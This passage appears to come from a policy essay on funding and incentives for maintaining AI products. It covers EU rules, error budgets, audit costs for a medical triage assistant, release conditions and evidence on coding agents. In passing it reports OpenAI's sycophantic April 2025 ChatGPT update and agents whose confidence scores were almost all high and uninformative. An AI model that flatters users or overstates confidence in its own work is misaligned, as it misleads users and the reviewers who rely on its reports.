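Some compliance costs are the same for a firm of any size. If a monitoring system and its records cost €200,000 a year, that is 2% of revenue for a vendor with sales of €10 million, but only 0.02% for one with sales of €1 billion. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the law firm COBALT, stresses that monitoring and documentation need resources continuously, so a small firm can't just pay for them once. If small vendors leave the market, hospitals will have fewer products to choose from and less power to punish a bad vendor by switching to another.

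The AI Act gives smaller companies a simpler quality system and lower caps on fines. The simpler system makes sense if a company's product also has fewer users, since it can then do less total harm. The lower fines are harder to defend, because they weaken the incentive for upkeep at the companies that can least afford it and so need the incentive most. It would be better to reduce the cost of upkeep, for example by giving small companies access to a shared set of old triage notes that a public body keeps up to date.

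### Old models and long support periods

Five years is a long time for a language model, given that Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. If a law forced developers to keep every model running for five years, engineers would spend much of their time maintaining models that few people should still be using. Each model would need its own security tests, and some customers would put off moving to a safer replacement.

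Neither the EU's Cyber Resilience Act nor its AI Act guarantees the hospital a fixed number of years with the same model. The Cyber Resilience Act requires support for a product, but the maker can often provide it by replacing the model inside. The AI Act accepts withdrawing or disabling a faulty system as a way to correct it.

The opposite danger is that makers will choose short lifetimes to avoid upkeep. If people expect to use a product for less than five years, the Cyber Resilience Act shortens the support period to match. Under the wording quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER II*, the Commission can set minimum periods for particular kinds of product if market data suggest that makers offer too little support. For AI, a sensible minimum would require the vendor to maintain the model it currently sells and to keep the old one safe until customers have had time to test its replacement.

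## How can companies reward upkeep from within?

A company can decide to maintain its models properly without a regulator telling it to, and it may save money by doing so. In the earlier example, a vendor that bears a quarter of the harm does best to spend about $550,000 a year on upkeep. Suppose it does only $200,000 worth because its engineers prefer to work on launches. Raising that to $550,000 would cost an extra $350,000 a year but save about $500,000 in refunds and lost customers. Total harm would fall from about $4 million to $2 million. The vendor would still spend far less than the best amount overall, $1.24 million, because better management doesn't make it bear any more of the harm.

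### Error budgets

The best-documented internal measure is the error budget, which comes from site reliability engineering, Google's name for having software engineers keep its services running. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, companies generally judge product developers on how fast they release and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the two groups have conflicting incentives. An error budget gives them a common rule. The product's managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget for failed requests. Developers can keep releasing while some of the budget is left. Once failures use it up, releases stop until the service recovers.

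Developers who want to launch next month therefore have a reason to test carefully this month. The rule also discourages too much upkeep. Google warns that a small gain in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it, and treats a service that far exceeds its target as a sign of wasted effort.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a sample policy for an online game. The game receives a million requests in four weeks, so a 99.9% success target gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If it exceeds that budget, the team halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If one incident uses over a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and carry out at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes.

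The budget period also matters. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if budgets reset each calendar month, a team that exceeds its budget on day 1 is frozen for weeks, while one that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to stop at all. A rolling 30-day window avoids this.

Most of the evidence that error budgets improve reliability is testimony from people who use them. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020), a survey report produced with Google, found that 46% of respondents had reliability targets. Of those, 90% took some action after missing a target, but more than half rarely or never reviewed their targets. *Notes on Service Level Objectives* reports an informal survey of practitioners by ericmustin, in which the most common complaint was that companies adopted targets and product owners then ignored them.

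Google says the system works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch. A team can also escape a freeze by loosening its reliability target, which Google considers legitimate when launches have become too difficult. Loosening the target can be the right choice if customers would prefer new features. But a team about to miss a launch date is badly placed to judge that, so someone outside the team should approve any change to the target.

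### A budget for bad answers

Suppose the triage vendor now sells to 167 hospitals, and its assistant gives about a million answers a month. The vendor counts an answer as bad if its urgency level is at least two levels off. It wants 99.5% of answers to be acceptable, so its budget is 5,000 bad answers a month. A computer can count failed requests, but to identify a bad answer, a doctor has to read the note and find out what happened to the patient.

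In March, doctors audit 2,000 random answers and find 16 bad ones, or 0.8%. That suggests 8,000 bad answers for the month, well over budget. But the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.008 × 0.992 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.2%, and the vendor can't be sure it has used up its budget.

The table shows what more certainty would cost if a doctor paid $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on each answer and every audit again gives an estimate of 0.8%.

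| Audit | Answers read | Cost per month | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,000 | $75,000 | 0.41% to 1.19% |
| Larger random sample | 5,000 | $187,500 | 0.55% to 1.05% |
| Very large random sample | 8,000 | $300,000 | 0.60% to 1.00% |
| Half from answers flagged as risky | 2,000 | $75,000 | 0.51% to 1.09% |

For the last audit, software flags the riskiest tenth of all answers, such as those that a nurse overrode or a second model disagreed with. Doctors read 1,000 flagged answers and find 62 bad ones, then read 1,000 unflagged answers and find two. Weighted by each group's share of all answers, the overall rate of bad answers is 0.1 × 6.2% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.8%. This audit costs the same as the original, and the vendor learns from it that it has probably overspent. Doctors have to read unflagged answers too, because the flags may miss a silent failure.

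Even the cheapest audit costs $900,000 a year, which is 9% of the vendor's revenue if each hospital pays $60,000. A smaller vendor would have to audit less often, so warnings would come later.

The vendor also has to decide in advance what to do when the result is unclear. If it freezes releases whenever an audit of 2,000 random answers finds a rate above 0.5%, it will freeze a good product with a true rate of 0.4% in about 18% of months. If it waits until the whole range is above 0.5%, it will catch a product with a true rate of 0.8% in only about one month in four. A gradual response makes more sense. One policy described by Google Cloud starts with an automatic alert. Reliability engineers then ask the developers for help, and they block releases only when the budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. The vendor could similarly order a second audit before freezing releases.

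A freeze may also do less for an AI product. Thurgood's policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so stopping changes removes the main cause. But the triage assistant got worse because a hospital replaced its form. A freeze at the vendor wouldn't have prevented that and would only have given engineers time to find the fault.

The easiest way to cheat is to count an answer as bad only if it is three levels off instead of two. A serious fault can also go unnoticed among many trivial ones in a single budget for bad answers, so heart patients need a separate budget. The vendor's medical director, who doesn't depend on the launch, should define both bad answers and the budgets.

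Commercial pressure is a harder problem, even where failures are easy to count. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Anthropic's service for software developers was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption, whereas a 99.9% target would have allowed about two. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and a strict error budget with that target would have delayed it. Many customers may have preferred the better model to a more reliable old one, but an error budget has little effect if a company waives it for every important launch.

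### Running what you build

Companies can also make the people who build a system responsible for it after launch. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described this in 2006 as "You build it, you run it". An engineer who has to get up at night when her code fails has a good reason to test it. She also knows how the code works, so she can fix it faster.

This works best for faults that set off an alarm, which the triage assistant's worst fault didn't do. To give its builders the same incentive to fix faults like that one, the vendor would have to send them the results of the monthly audit and make them responsible for investigating bad answers. Otherwise they could avoid being woken at night by making the alarms less sensitive.

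Many companies seem to leave the monitoring of AI models to reliability engineers rather than to the people who built the models. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that 67% of the reliability engineers it surveyed in 2026 already had to monitor AI models. In *The SRE Report 2026*, from another vendor, LogicMonitor, only 13% of respondents felt very or extremely confident about monitoring AI reliability. Both companies profit from that worry, but if they are right, many of the people monitoring models aren't sure how to do it.

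Teams also break up, so each live model needs a named owner. The owner should know which customers use the model, when its developer will retire it and when somebody last tested it. Before she changes jobs, her manager should have to name a successor.

Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for many websites, has a strict version of this rule. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team that owns a service must define how to tell whether a release has succeeded, how to introduce it gradually and what to do if it fails. The rule covered software releases but not changes to settings and data. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to a machine-learning model that detects bots brought down much of the network for more than two hours. An AI vendor could leave the same gap by naming an owner for the model but not for the prompt or filters.

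A company can satisfy the rule on paper by naming one engineer as the owner of 40 models. Ownership means little unless the owner has time for the work and can roll back a bad update without asking the product manager.

### Reserved time

A vendor could reserve 10 of each engineer's 40 weekly hours for upkeep, so that engineers don't have to justify doing each repair instead of building a new feature. This is the simplest protection against the capability trap, in which a team that skips upkeep looks more productive for several months.

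Protected time appears to be rare. A 2025 press release on Business Wire reports that over two-thirds of respondents to a reliability survey often felt pressure to put release schedules first. In LogicMonitor's survey, only 6% had protected time for learning during working hours. A company that can't protect time for learning will probably also struggle to protect time for repairs, which the 6% figure doesn't cover.

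Companies make time for upkeep more readily after a disaster. After a second outage in December 2025, Cloudflare gave reliability work top priority and let teams pause other projects. The effort took a little over two quarters. Cloudflare says it now introduces most internal settings changes gradually, has added reliability targets for all services and has rehearsed emergency repairs with more than 200 staff. It also says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible because the changes address the faults that caused them, but the next outage may have a different cause.

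Managers can divert hours reserved for upkeep by labelling feature work as maintenance or by borrowing the hours until after the next launch. A simple defence is to require teams to return borrowed hours by a deadline. For example, a team that uses 100 upkeep hours for a March launch must return them by June or lose its next release date. The vendor should also review the ten-hour figure each year, since a stable product may need only five.

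### Credit for failures that didn't happen

In the multitask model, promotion works like a bonus for launches, so a company that wants upkeep has to count upkeep in promotion decisions. Like upkeep, security work leaves little to see when it succeeds. After several serious security failures, Microsoft said in 2024 that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security milestones and consider security in every employee's performance review.

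Some prevented failures can still be measured. Suppose an engineer writes a test that blocks an update, and the vendor then reruns old notes through the rejected version and finds that it would have raised the share of heart patients rated too low from 5% to 20%. With ten heart patients a day in each of 167 hospitals, her test prevented about 250 mistakes a day. She can cite that figure in her case for promotion as easily as a colleague can cite a new feature.

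But counting prevented failures could reward engineers who write careless code and then catch their own mistakes. Another team should therefore judge how serious each fault was and whether the person who found it had also caused it. The vendor could also credit work that leaves a clear record, such as deleting the forgotten "chest" line or moving every hospital to a new model without increasing errors.

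A promotion committee can also ignore new criteria that reward upkeep. A vendor could check for this by comparing how often it promotes people who mainly launch products and people who mainly maintain them. If the gap is unchanged two years after the criteria take effect, they haven't worked.

### Conditions for release

A company is most willing to pay for upkeep when it wants to launch something. Before approving a release, its management could require a named owner, a set of tests, and money for monitoring and retirement. If the new version will be in use for 14 months, auditing 2,000 of its answers each month would cost $1.05 million. The product team would have to find that money before the launch, while it could still choose a smaller one.

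AI companies have published some conditions of this kind. Before its sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, OpenAI used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to stop a launch. After the update, it committed to treating such problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and trial users liked the model. In April 2026, after its coding tool got worse, Anthropic promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the same version as the public.

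These promises are sensible responses to faults that each company had just suffered, but they mainly concern testing before and during a release. In their posts, neither company commits to funding monitoring for the life of a model or to planning its retirement in advance. Each company can also change its promises without asking anyone. The best evidence that a promise works would be a launch the company delayed because of it.

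Teams can get around a release condition by calling a new version a preview or a minor update. OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Managers can also take back upkeep funding after it is approved. The vendor could prevent this by moving the money to the model's owner on launch day, so that a manager who wants it back has to ask the owner.

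When a rival launches first, managers will want to waive the condition. They should sometimes be allowed to, but the waiver should carry a senior executive's name and an end date. If upkeep still isn't funded after 60 days, the vendor should stop selling the new version to more hospitals.

### Agents that update and repair software

AI agents could make all these reforms less important by doing upkeep cheaply. Simpler programs have proposed software updates for years. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites Mirhosseini and Parnin's finding that projects with automatic proposals updated the outside code they relied on 1.6 times as often. The projects accepted only about a third of the proposals, and developers worried, among other things, that updates would break their own code.

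An agent can also rewrite the code that an update breaks. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real updates that had needed such repairs. The best combination of model and tool completed 49.3% of them. Failing agents often corrected some of the affected files and missed others, and instructions to consult the documentation and search the whole project raised the best result to about 57%. The researchers chose difficult updates, and companies have released stronger models since, so the success rate on ordinary updates is probably much higher now. But an update can pass its tests and still be wrong. The paper mentions an automated update at Spotify that passed the company's checks and then failed for users.

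*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared changes that agents and people made to open-source Python projects. It counted how often a change to a file removed or altered something that other code might rely on.

| Kind of work | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Making code faster | 4.12% | 0.90% |
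| Restructuring code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents did better than people at fixing bugs but worse at restructuring and chores, which make up much of routine upkeep. The comparison is rough, since people may give agents different chores from the ones they do themselves, and some of the flagged changes affect nobody. The agents' own confidence scores did not help in deciding what to review, because 99.9% of them were at least 8 out of 10.

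Agents may also create more upkeep when they choose outside code. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026), 2.5% of the versions agents chose had known security flaws, compared with 1.6% of those people chose. Fixing the agents' choices required a major upgrade 37% of the time, compared with 13% for people's choices.

The evidence on documentation is more encouraging. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers and compared them with others whose projects had no agents. Descriptions of code changes became 76.8% longer once their projects had agents, and testing improved slightly. Longer descriptions aren't always better, but engineers who later work on the code would rather have too much explanation than none.

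### Twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best study of a whole company. In June 2025 a mid-sized software company set out to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The researchers examined 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers and found that output per developer had roughly doubled by April 2026, while the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly.

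That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But even if the share of changes that are reversed stays steady, more output means more failures. At the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer's changes rose 1.8-fold and reversals 1.4-fold. He and colleagues also warn that reversals don't measure incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain. The gains were clear only in newer projects, at about 44% when a developer was using AI. In projects from before 2022, where old shortcuts accumulate, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance.

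The company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. If upkeep rises in proportion to code, agents would have to cut the cost per line by 38% to keep the total the same.

Somebody also has to check the agents' work. The number of changes per reviewer doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. None of this affected the company's chosen measure of success, so an engineer who spent her month reviewing carefully would have looked unproductive.

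Public code from AI developers follows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that, by June 2026, human reviewers were writing 64% fewer comments per line on AI-assisted changes than on changes in early 2024. Comments on other changes fell by 54%, so AI-assisted code is not the only reason. Awan also found that review became faster and more lenient in projects without agents.

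Automated reviewers are improving. When Anthropic tested its review tool on the change that had made Claude Code forgetful, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew the change was faulty, and a useful reviewer must also avoid false alarms on thousands of good changes.

For the triage vendor, agents could make patching and documentation much cheaper. An agent might rewrite the prompt for a new intake form and update the change record within an hour. The $75,000 audit is harder to automate because doctors have to determine the right answers. If a second model did the first reading and doctors checked 200 of its 2,000 judgments, their bill would fall to $7,500 a month. The vendor would then rely on those few checks to detect when the second model started making mistakes, and a manager looking for savings could cancel them without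 any immediate effect on the product.
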